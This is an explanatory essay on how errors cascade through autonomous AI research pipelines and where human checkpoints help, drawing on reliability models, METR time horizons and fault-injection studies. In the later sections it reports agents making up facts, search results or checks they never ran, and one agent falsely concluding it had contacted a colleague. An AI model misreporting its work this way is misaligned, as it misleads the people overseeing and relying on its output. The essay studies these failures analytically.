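# Error cascades in autonomous AI research, and whether human checkpoints stop them

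## What is an autonomous research pipeline, and what is an error cascade?

An autonomous research pipeline is a sequence of stages in which AI systems take a research project from a question to a finished paper, with each stage working from the output of earlier ones. An error cascade happens when a mistake at one stage goes unnoticed and alters or invalidates the work of later stages that build on it. Human researchers have always been prone to this. For example, a laboratory can spend a year studying a mislabelled sample. But since 2024, software has been able to run the whole sequence in hours, for a few dollars, with nobody reading what passes between stages.

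### The stages, and what passes between them

Researchers don't agree on how to divide the work into stages. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts eight, which continue past the paper to peer review and posters. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, a page in a Harvard handbook for researchers, lists six, and a system called AutoResearchClaw has 23. Seven are enough to follow the process: question, literature, design, code, experiment, analysis and paper.

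*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025), an open-source system from January 2025, assigns each stage of research to AI agents with job titles, which makes the hand-offs easy to see. A person supplies the question. A "PhD" agent searches for papers, reads abstracts and some full texts, and adds papers to a source list until it reaches a set length. Using this list, the PhD agent and a "Postdoc" agent agree on a design that specifies which models to test, on which data and in what steps. Two engineer agents follow the design to write the code that prepares the data. A separate module writes the experiment code, runs it and keeps the versions that score best. The PhD and Postdoc agents discuss the results until they settle on an interpretation, which the PhD agent and a "Professor" agent use to write the draft.

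After three reviewer agents score the draft, the PhD agent decides whether to stop or go back to the planning, experiment or interpretation stage.

Each stage usually passes on a record much shorter than the work behind it. In The AI Scientist, an earlier system, a coding assistant writes notes after every experiment "in the style of an experimental journal" and describes each plot. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) intended those notes and figures to contain everything needed for the write-up. If the notes are wrong or leave out something important, the write-up starts with the same error or gap.

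*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that works in a loop. It observes the state of things, chooses an action such as running a program or opening a file, observes the result, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. A language model that answers one prompt is not yet an agent. The harness is the software around the model that makes the loop possible. It holds the instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules, and is usually where people add checks to a pipeline. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including every message, action, tool output and change of state. A reasoning trace is only the text a model produces while working towards an answer, and users may see all of it, a summary, or nothing. The finished paper includes very little of the trajectory or the reasoning trace.

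### One wrong filter, followed to the conclusion

Suppose a university gives an AI tutor to 500 students and withholds it from another 500, then asks a pipeline whether the tutor helps students pass the course. The data file has one row per student. The exam mark is blank for students who dropped the course, and far more students dropped it in the tutor group. The coding agent mistakes the blanks for missing data and writes a line that deletes those rows, a routine step.

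| | Tutor | No tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Students enrolled | 500 | 500 |
| Dropped the course (mark blank) | 150 | 50 |
| Sat the exam | 350 | 450 |
| Passed | 280 | 315 |
| Pass rate after the filter | 80% | 70% |
| Pass rate among all enrolled | 56% | 63% |

After the filter the tutor group is ten points ahead. Count everyone who enrolled and it is seven points behind.

The wrong answer can reach the paper even if every later step in the pipeline works properly. The analysis agent gets a tidy file of 800 rows and does correct arithmetic on it. It finds a ten-point gain and plans a follow-up on which students gain most, and that analysis also produces results. The writing agent finds published studies that would explain why tutoring works so well, and it ends the paper by recommending that the university buy the tutor for everyone.

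Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between faults, errors and failures. The *fault* is the cause, here the line of code that deletes blank rows. The *error* is the incorrect system state that the fault produces, here a data file with 200 students missing. The *failure* is the wrong final result, here the recommendation to buy. The distinction is useful because one can occur without the next. The same line would have deleted nothing if no student had dropped the course, and the error might never have become a failure if a later stage had compared the 800 rows with the enrolment list.

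A paper can also contain several errors without a cascade. Suppose the same draft cites a study that does not exist and mislabels an axis in one figure. These errors are unrelated to the filter and to each other, so an editor can correct each one separately. But correcting only the headline pass rate would leave the follow-up analysis, the choice of supporting studies and the recommendation based on the bad file. One practical test for a cascade is to fix the earliest error and rerun the later stages. If the later errors disappear, they were part of a cascade. Language models can give different outputs on different runs, so a single rerun may not be conclusive.

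In a real case of this kind, in mathematics, OpenAI released a batch of results from an internal model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts the same day it withdrew the three. The count alone doesn't show whether those revisions shared a cause, which is a general problem with lists of corrections.

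### Four things called a checkpoint

The obvious remedy is to stop and check the work along the way. But people use "checkpoint" for at least four different arrangements, which affect the tutor study in very different ways.

In machine learning, "checkpoint" most often means a saved copy of a model's weights, or of a pipeline's files and progress, from which a crashed run can resume. The copy keeps any errors made before it was saved, so one saved after the filter ran would still contain the 800 rows.

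It can also mean an automatic test. Agent Laboratory checks its data-preparation code with a Python compiler before accepting it, and when an experiment program won't run, the system tries to repair it up to three times before trying a different change. The tutor filter would pass because it is valid Python. A test that compared row counts before and after cleaning would flag it, but someone has to think of that test beforehand.

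In a pause for approval, the pipeline waits until a person lets it continue, sends the work back or ends the run. Whether this catches the filter depends on what the person looks at. Someone who sees "1,000 rows in, 800 rows out" has a fair chance of noticing the problem, but they have very little to go on if they see only a summary saying that the data are clean.

In a pause for information, a person supplies information the pipeline did not have. In the tutor study, the person would only need to say that a blank mark means the student dropped out. That fact may not be recorded anywhere in the data, and if it isn't, more checking inside the pipeline is unlikely to find it.

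In Agent Laboratory's "co-pilot" mode, a person reviews the work at the end of each subtask and either lets it proceed or has the agents repeat it with notes, such as a request to include a paper they missed. Combining approval and information in one checkpoint is sensible, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If co-pilot mode produces better papers, the person may have stopped bad work or contributed good ideas, and the final paper's score can't be used to distinguish these effects.

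For the study of error cascades, a *human checkpoint* is a planned point where the pipeline stops until a person approves, corrects or ends the run. Saved states do not count as checkpoints. A *gate* is broader and covers any check, human or automatic, that can keep work from passing to the next stage. Stopping an error without repairing it is called *containment*. For example, if a reviewer ends the tutor study and nobody reruns it, the university has no answer rather than a wrong one.

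*Full autonomy* means a run with no human input after the initial instruction. Much of what people describe as autonomous doesn't meet that definition. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system. In "human-in-the-loop" systems, a person reviews each change. In "human-on-the-loop" systems, work is evaluated using an automatic signal and people audit the outcome. Closed loops have no human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed on AI systems that improve themselves or their outputs fell under human-on-the-loop.

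### From The AI Scientist to the systems of 2026

Attempts to automate discovery go back to the 1970s. In August 2024, the company Sakana AI and academic partners released The AI Scientist, the first pipeline to cover the whole path from idea to paper in machine learning. It had to start from a small working program that trained a model in minutes. It proposed ideas, discarded those too close to published work, edited the program, ran up to five rounds of experiments and wrote a paper, all for under $15. Another language model then reviewed the paper. Most later systems follow the same plan, as *Agon* (2026) observes.

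Agent Laboratory came out five months later with a different purpose, which was to help people carry out their own ideas. A person supplies the idea and can then stay involved throughout or leave the rest to the agents. Producing a paper with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, cost $2.33.

The AI Scientist-v2 (2025) dropped the starting program and searched a branching tree of possible experiments. Its developers tested it by submitting three papers to a workshop, which accepted one (*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, 2026).

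By 2026, pipelines were running at a larger scale. Kong and colleagues describe FARS, which ran continuously for 228 hours and produced 100 papers, or one every 2.3 hours. At that rate, even skimming each paper is a serious job for a person, and checking the code would take longer still. They also describe ARIS, which ran more than 20 experiments overnight and removed claims from its draft that the results did not support. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) points out that researchers increasingly hand research to general coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, instead of dedicated pipelines, although these agents were not designed for research.

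These systems differ a good deal in where they put their gates. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), in which an agent changes a training program, trains briefly, and keeps each change only if an automatic test shows that a chosen metric improved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists a computational physics project that went from literature search to manuscript in six days, for which people supplied the field, curated knowledge and review gates. The Kempner Institute considers fully autonomous research agents still largely at the pilot stage and advises treating their results as leads to verify.

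### How much research people now delegate

Researchers inside AI companies mostly delegate one task at a time to agents, rather than whole papers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without human intervention 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs and serves models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

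OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so some of the rise could come from people learning what suits an agent. The amount of work they delegate is clearer. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

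The remaining 54% of the shorter tasks include any that an agent finished with help, so they are not all failures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 6 September, an earlier report under the same main title, reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the tasks, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes, which might well include the unnoticed mistakes that start a cascade.

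Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a different measure. It reports that the company's model, Claude, "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings behind the figure come from Claude itself, so the 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%.

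OpenAI's percentages describe single tasks of a few hours each. A research project consists of many such tasks, and the output of one is the input of the next.

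## Does the chance of failure multiply with every step?

The usual argument that long chains of AI work are unreliable assumes that each step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probabilities then multiply, so all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. If p = 0.95, ten steps all succeed about 60% of the time, and twenty steps about 36% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how many steps a model can complete before its chance of a perfect run falls to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance of a perfect run, that is about 14 steps at p = 0.95, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Once steps are fairly reliable, a gain that looks trivial on a single-step test makes much longer projects possible.

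Both calculations assume that steps fail independently, that they are equally hard, that nothing corrects a mistake, and that any mistake ruins the result. None of these assumptions is quite true of research. Some make the calculated chance of failure too high, and others make it too low.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

*meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a ten-stage pipeline for systematic reviews, which gather and combine all the research on a medical question. People make decisions at five points in the pipeline. Lin and Yeh calculate the 60% figure for their own system, but argue that it "substantially overstates the problem". They say that people correct errors at the decision points, that many errors do not compound because a wrongly excluded study is simply absent, and that the calculations are done by ordinary statistical code, which a language model can't corrupt.

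The point about statistical code is right but makes little difference, because making one of the ten stages perfect only raises the share of clean runs from 60% to 63%. Leaving out one small trial may change nothing, but leaving out the largest could reverse the finding. Lin and Yeh write elsewhere in the paper that nobody has yet tested whether human oversight improves or degrades the pipeline's accuracy. They report no validation data, so their 95% figure is only an illustration.

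What counts as a step also matters. Lin and Yeh cite a rival system, otto-SR, that is 93.1% accurate at extracting data from studies. If that is the chance of getting any one value right, a review that needs ten values has only a 49% chance of getting through this single stage without an error.

Multiplying the steps' chances of success gives the exact chance of a run with no mistakes, even when steps affect one another, if p means the chance that a step succeeds *given that every earlier step succeeded*. So when one mistake makes further mistakes more likely, the faulty runs get worse but the share of clean runs stays the same. The calculation goes wrong when it uses a single average p for projects that differ in difficulty.

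The chance of failure differs from task to task, at least in the tests described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models mostly on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs each task several times. Among tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

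Suppose half of all projects are easy, with a 99% chance of success at each step, and half are hard, with a 91% chance. The average is still 95%, but 65% of ten-step runs finish without a failure, compared with 60% if every project had a 95% chance at each step. For twenty-step runs, the figures are 48% and 36%. Most of the successful runs are easy projects, because 82% of easy projects get through twenty steps without a failure, compared with 15% of hard ones.

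Steps are not equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. If every minute of human work added the same risk, the 30-minute tasks would have been clearly harder than the two-minute ones.

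Accuracy can also change during a task. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running sum, adding one number per turn, and to answer without writing out any reasoning. The best model in that test, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first turn. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chance of a perfect run would have stayed at or above 50% for 68 turns, but it fell below 50% within 15. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on, partly because models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, though this effect only worsens runs that already contain a mistake. Models that reason before answering did far better, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

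A pipeline fails less often when the agent corrects some of its own mistakes. Agent Laboratory, for example, tries to repair an experiment program that won't run. If a step goes wrong 5% of the time and the agent notices and fixes half of those mistakes, p is effectively 0.975, and 78% of ten-step runs end with no uncorrected mistakes. But agents can notice a crash much more easily than a line of code that runs and deletes the wrong students from the data.

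Finally, a mistake doesn't always make a paper's conclusion wrong. A paper with a mislabelled axis is not a clean run, but its conclusion may still be correct. So if the values of p are right, pⁿ is closer to a minimum for the share of papers with correct conclusions than to an estimate of it.

### Do agents have a half-life?

METR's data can be used to test whether the chance of failure multiplies with every step in real tasks. METR defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The AI is usually several times faster.

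Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a human would need to do it. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, the chance of success declines with task length like radioactive decay, and the agent's half-life is its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks.

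If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. Human testers' success rate seemed to fall more slowly as tasks got longer. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard, that means 6% at twelve hours, but the actual figure was above 20%.

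Hamilton (2026) called the constant rate "mechanistically implausible" because a two-day task is probably different in kind from a two-hour one. He fitted the data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the hazard changes as a task goes on. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord put k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

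The difference is large away from the 50% mark. At a constant hazard, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 0.1% of ten-hour tasks and 93% of six-minute tasks. With k = 0.6, it would complete 6% and 84%. The choice of curve matters even more at high reliability. The Weibull curve puts the task length for 99% success at a twentieth of what METR's curve gives, and Ord concluded that nobody knows which is right. This uncertainty complicates planning a research pipeline, where 99% success per stage would be a reasonable target.

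*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation that doesn't involve steps. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, much like a chess player's rating, and the chance of success depends on how the agent's rating compares with the task's. This model explains the data about as well as the step-based one. If this model is right, agents fail at long tasks more often because those tasks tend to be harder, and dividing one into short stages would not necessarily make it easier.

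The newest objection is that the falling hazard may be an illusion. In the example of easy and hard projects, 5% of runs fail at the first step. Among runs that survive twenty steps, only 2.3% fail at the next one, because most of the hard projects have already failed. The hazard seems to fall even though it is constant within each project. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a success curve across different tasks, however precisely measured, can't rule out a hazard that *rises* within each task.

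Zhao also tested whether the same steps stay equally hard when the task around them gets longer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through 100 chains of simple calculations in which each result fed into the next. It attempted each chain eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48, and the first 24 steps were identical in both versions. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when it had to continue. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and tasks of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 percentage points. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect in both models.

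The models were small and the task was artificial, so the size of the gap may not carry over to research. But the result directly shows that p can fall as n grows. If the same happens in research, a success rate measured on short tasks is too optimistic for the same steps inside a long project.

METR's recent figures are too imprecise to settle which account is right. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. On 20 November it published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon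 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but would hardly change how fast the horizons double. Even an accurate 12-hour horizon on tasks that a program can score would not be a forecast for 12 hours of research, because much of that work depends on judgment.

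### Adding a check to a ten-stage pipeline

The simple model is still useful for comparing places to put a check, because every arrangement rests on the same assumptions. Suppose a pipeline has ten stages with p = 0.95, a check catches 70% of the faulty runs that reach it, and someone perfectly repairs every run it catches. With no check, 599 of 1,000 runs finish without a fault.

If the check comes after stage 3 instead, 857 of the 1,000 runs are clean when they reach it (0.95³ ≈ 0.857) and 143 are faulty. The check catches 100 of the faulty ones, so 957 clean runs enter stage 4. The remaining seven stages leave 69.8% of those clean (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.698), so 668 runs finish clean.

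The same check does much better at the end. It catches 281 of the 401 runs that are faulty by then, bringing the total of clean runs to 880. The early check can't catch faults that arise in the seven of ten stages that come after it.

But this assumes that an early fault is as easy to see at the end as a later one. In the tutor study, the 200 missing students would be easier to notice just after data cleaning than in the finished paper. Suppose the end check catches only 20% of runs whose first fault arose in stages 1 to 3, but still 70% of the other faulty runs. It then catches 29 of the 143 runs in the first group and 181 of the 259 in the second, and the total falls to about 809.

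Adding the early check to this weaker end check recovers the loss. After stage 3, 957 runs are clean and 43 are still faulty. Of the clean runs, 668 stay clean to the end and 289 pick up a first fault later. The end check catches 9 of the 43 and 202 of the 289. Together with the 668 clean runs, that makes 879.

| Checks | Clean before any end check | Repaired at the end | Share clean |
|---|---|---|---|
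| None | 599 | – | 0.60 |
| After stage 3 | 668 | – | 0.67 |
| At the end, early faults easy to see | 599 | 281 | 0.88 |
| At the end, early faults hard to see | 599 | 210 | 0.81 |
| Both, early faults hard to see at the end | 668 | 211 | 0.88 |

The early check adds seven percentage points here. If early faults had stayed easy to see, it would have added only two, raising the share from 0.88 to 0.90. The calculation assumes that a fault missed after stage 3 is no harder to catch later than other early faults. That is doubtful if the same model does both checks, but only 9 of the 1,000 runs depend on this assumption.

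Early checks also help when late repairs take more work. If a fault arose in the first three stages, finding it after stage 3 instead of at the end means redoing seven fewer stages. Over the 100 runs that the early check catches, that is 700 fewer stages to redo.

### Imperfect repair and false alarms

Assuming perfect repair is optimistic, especially when the fault is found at the end. Fixing a stage 1 fault in a finished paper means redoing all ten stages, and if they are no more reliable the second time, the new version has only a 60% chance of being free of faults. A repair made right after stage 3 redoes at most three stages, so its chance is at least 86%.

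Failed repairs reduce the value of checking, even if early and late repairs are equally reliable. Suppose half of all repairs leave the fault in place. When early faults are hard to see, the end check alone then gives 0.70 instead of 0.81, and both checks together give 0.74 instead of 0.88. The early check therefore adds three and a half points instead of seven.

A reviewer who can't repair a faulty run can still stop it. If the reviewer uses the 70% end check only to stop faulty runs, 281 of the 1,000 runs produce no paper. Of the remaining 719 papers, 599 are clean. The check therefore raises the share of papers that are clean from 60% to 83%, but it doesn't produce any more clean papers.

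False alarms matter more for early checks, because most runs are still clean then. Suppose a check also flags 10% of clean runs. After stage 3 it flags 100 faulty runs and 86 clean ones, so nearly half the alarms are false. At the end it flags 281 faulty runs and 60 clean ones. If the reviewer rechecks the flagged runs and lets the clean ones continue, the false alarms only take up time. If the reviewer ends every run flagged at stage 3, that discards 86 clean runs along with the 100 faulty ones. If a quarter of unnecessary repairs introduce a new fault, the chance that a run finishes clean with only the early check falls from 0.67 to 0.65.

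The ratio of false alarms to real faults gets worse as the pipeline improves. With p = 0.99, only 30 of the 1,000 runs are faulty after stage 3. The same check catches 21 of them and flags 97 clean runs, so the reviewer investigates nearly five false alarms for every real fault found.

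## How does an early mistake reach the final result?

The ten-stage calculation counts a run as either clean or faulty, so it doesn't show how a fault in stage 1 reaches stage 10. This can happen in two ways. A later step can work correctly on a wrong input, as when the analysis agent in the tutor study computes accurate pass rates for the wrong 800 students. The mistake can also make later steps more likely to go wrong themselves. The difference matters because rechecking the analysis agent's arithmetic would never reveal the missing students.

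### How a guess becomes a fact

A language model gets almost all its information about a project from its context, the text that the harness supplies at each step. The context includes the plan, the notes, messages from other agents and the output of tools. If one of these contains a false statement, later steps will use that statement until something removes it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and concluded that it had asked Alex. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. Two observations in its log showed the mistake, but the agent never went back to them.

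When one agent writes a summary for another, it can leave out the reasons for doubt. A note that begins as "possibly the 2021 final, not yet checked" can reach the next agent as "the 2021 final". *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies deep-research systems, whose agents search the web over many steps and combine what they find into a report with citations. It compares this process to a game of telephone, in which both the content and its citations can change at each hand-off.

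An early guess also affects what an agent looks for next. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to identify a snooker match from clues about the players' scores, the year the loser turned professional and the month the referee gained international status. The paper divides each run into *spans*, stretches of work with a single local goal, and this run had eight.

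In the first span, the agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final, in which Zhao Xintong beat Luca Brecel, before checking it against all the clues. In the third, it called the match a strong candidate and looked up when Zhao had turned professional. The year, 2016, was in the right range, but the clue was about the loser. The agent then spent three spans looking for the date the referee gained international status and never found it. It still counted 2016 as satisfying the clue about the loser, and its final answer was the wrong match.

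Nearly all of the agent's many checks were about one match. This is *anchoring*, which means giving an early candidate so much weight that later work tries to confirm or patch it instead of looking for alternatives. Wang, Feng and colleagues identified 18 types of fault, including "overanchoring". It was less common than gaps in the evidence, but runs that contained it were more likely to end in a wrong answer.

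Reviewers can also miss an early mistake. Most of the simpler AI auditing methods applied to the snooker run flagged only the confusion between winner and loser in the seventh span, not the choice of match in the first span that had led to it.

### When earlier errors cause new ones

In the snooker run, the later errors followed from the first through reasoning that a reader can trace. Errors can also raise a model's error rate on steps that don't depend on them. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and tested for it with the task in which models keep a running sum.

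In one experiment, researchers replaced a model's earlier answers in the chat with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so the measure excludes errors inherited from earlier turns.

Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start because the context was longer. It fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models lost less accuracy to the longer context, but not to the errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text,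 and a history full of errors makes another error likely.

Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. At turn 100, the Qwen3 "thinking" models kept about the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task rather than continue the pattern. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started each turn fresh, and its reasoning traces did not refer to its earlier answers.

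Reasoning before acting may stop a model's old errors from causing new ones, which is encouraging because leading models now usually reason first. But it may do nothing about a wrong figure that the agent has to use. In a running sum, a model can easily ignore its old answers because the original numbers are all still in the prompt. A writing agent that receives only a summary of the results can't go back to the data.

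It is also unclear how common self-conditioning is in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for runs in which an agent kept repeating its earlier mistakes. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). They note that judging which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake simply because the task is too hard for it.

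Asking models to check their own earlier answers worked poorly. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but then the checks filled their context. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked much better. But this is safe only when the deleted turns contain nothing the model still needs, and a research agent often needs to know what it decided at the start.

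### A wrong number that stays wrong

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured which of a small model's abilities fail over 400 easy steps. The model, Qwen3-8B, ran without reasoning. At each step it received a record and had to write how many records it had processed, copy a code, add two numbers and say whether the code had appeared before.

In 20 runs the model never got the count wrong, but it got worse at recognizing repeated codes. The chance of a first mistake at each step rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards, partly because the longest gaps between repeats came late in the task. But the model also reported new codes as old ones 39 times after step 200, compared with once before it.

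Serval then changed one count in the model's history to a number ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, correctly adding one at each step, so every later total was wrong too. When a reminder of the true count came before every later step, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

A single reminder was much less reliable. In a separate test, Serval disrupted the count by adding irrelevant text before each step, and gave one reminder after the first error. Of the fifteen runs with an error, the count never recovered in five, recovered and stayed right in four, and recovered but later went wrong again in four. Of the other two runs, one recovered only briefly and one ended too soon to tell.

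If larger models behave the same way, telling an agent once that a figure is wrong may not be enough while the old figure still appears throughout its notes. Correcting the notes themselves would be safer. But Serval tested only one small model on an artificial task, and the experimenter supplied the correct count, which a real pipeline would need to get from another reliable source.

Text added to help the model can also cause errors. When Serval gave the model a list of the codes seen so far before each step, it made fewer mistakes in recognizing repeats, but the count went wrong in all 20 runs. A list of irrelevant codes in the same format was about as disruptive, so the extra text itself may have been the problem.

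### What happens when researchers plant a mistake

Researchers can't prove from the records of failed runs that an early mistake caused the failure, because a hard task may cause both. They can avoid this problem by running the same task with and without a planted mistake.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, introduced errors into tool calls from seven models, using simulated tools for calendars, weather and medical records. After the model wrote its first tool call, a program changed one detail before the tool ran. A request for the weather in London might become one for Manchester, or a date might move by 180 days. The new value was in a valid format. The model still had the original question in its context, so it could notice that the result answered a different one.

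| | Pairs of runs | Wrong answers, no planted mistake | Wrong answers, planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| Pairs where every tool call in the altered run worked | 376 | 26.3% | 71.0% |

Across all pairs, planting one wrong detail raised the share of wrong answers by 22 percentage points. Of the 516 tasks that a model got right without the planted mistake, it got 286 (55%) wrong when the mistake was planted. In 157 of those 286, the agent never repeated the call with the correct detail. Another 47 pairs went from wrong to right, so not every change was due to the planted mistake.

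The overall figure is probably too low for an agent that uses its tools properly. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tools in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually nothing to corrupt. It scored badly both with and without the planted mistake, and the near-zero difference could be mistaken for robustness.

In the pairs where the altered run's tool calls all worked, the rise was 44.7 points. Gurram treats this figure as descriptive rather than causal, because the planted mistake could have affected which runs ended up in that group. The results for individual models avoid this problem. The rise was 25 to 36 points for the five models that ran a tool in most of their altered runs.

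These were older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, and newer ones may be better at noticing a result for the wrong city. The harness also didn't show the models which parameters each tool accepted, which caused many failed calls. The experiment shows that agents often pass on a wrong input even when they have the information to question it, but the tasks were short, so it doesn't measure what happens over ten stages of research.

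The size of the effect also depended heavily on how Gurram graded the answers. The figures above come from a program that compared each answer with the values the correct tool calls would have returned. When three language models graded the same answers by vote, the rise was only 2.5 points. The models had only a description of the task to check against, and they marked most answers wrong in both versions.

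Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted mistakes in groups of agents. Three Qwen models answered questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agents worked in six layouts, including a chain, a debate, a vote and a mesh. The researchers gave a factual error either to all the agents, through their shared input, or to only one agent.

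Averaged over the six layouts, the shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model. An error given to one agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points, presumably because the others still had correct information. The largest model was the most accurate in every layout without a planted error, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared. The loss also depended on the layout. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a layout with rounds of feedback.

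The later stages of a research pipeline often use the same data file, source list or plan, so a mistake in it can affect all of them. In *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025), AI agents carried out three psychology studies, from hypothesis to manuscript, using data from the same 288 participants. A fault in how the system recorded those data would have affected all three papers. Adding more agents gives little protection if they all read the same wrong file.

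Yu and colleagues also tested how easily they could trace a problem to its source. They disabled one agent in a group and tried to identify it from the changes in the agents' messages. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most was correct 43% of the time. A method that first subtracted the changes each agent inherited from earlier ones was correct 77% of the time. So the agent whose output changes most may only be passing on an earlier agent's error.

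### Where faults entered in 95 failed runs

To see where errors arise when nobody plants them, Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Anthropic's model Claude read the full log of each run and identified the earliest fault that led to the failure. Of the 95 runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failures on question-answering tasks. None of them was a research project.

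In the 88 runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 42% of faults, the largest group, an agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact, a search result or a check it had never carried out. In 71 of the 95 runs, the fault first affected the agents' own plans and beliefs, rather than a tool or an outside system.

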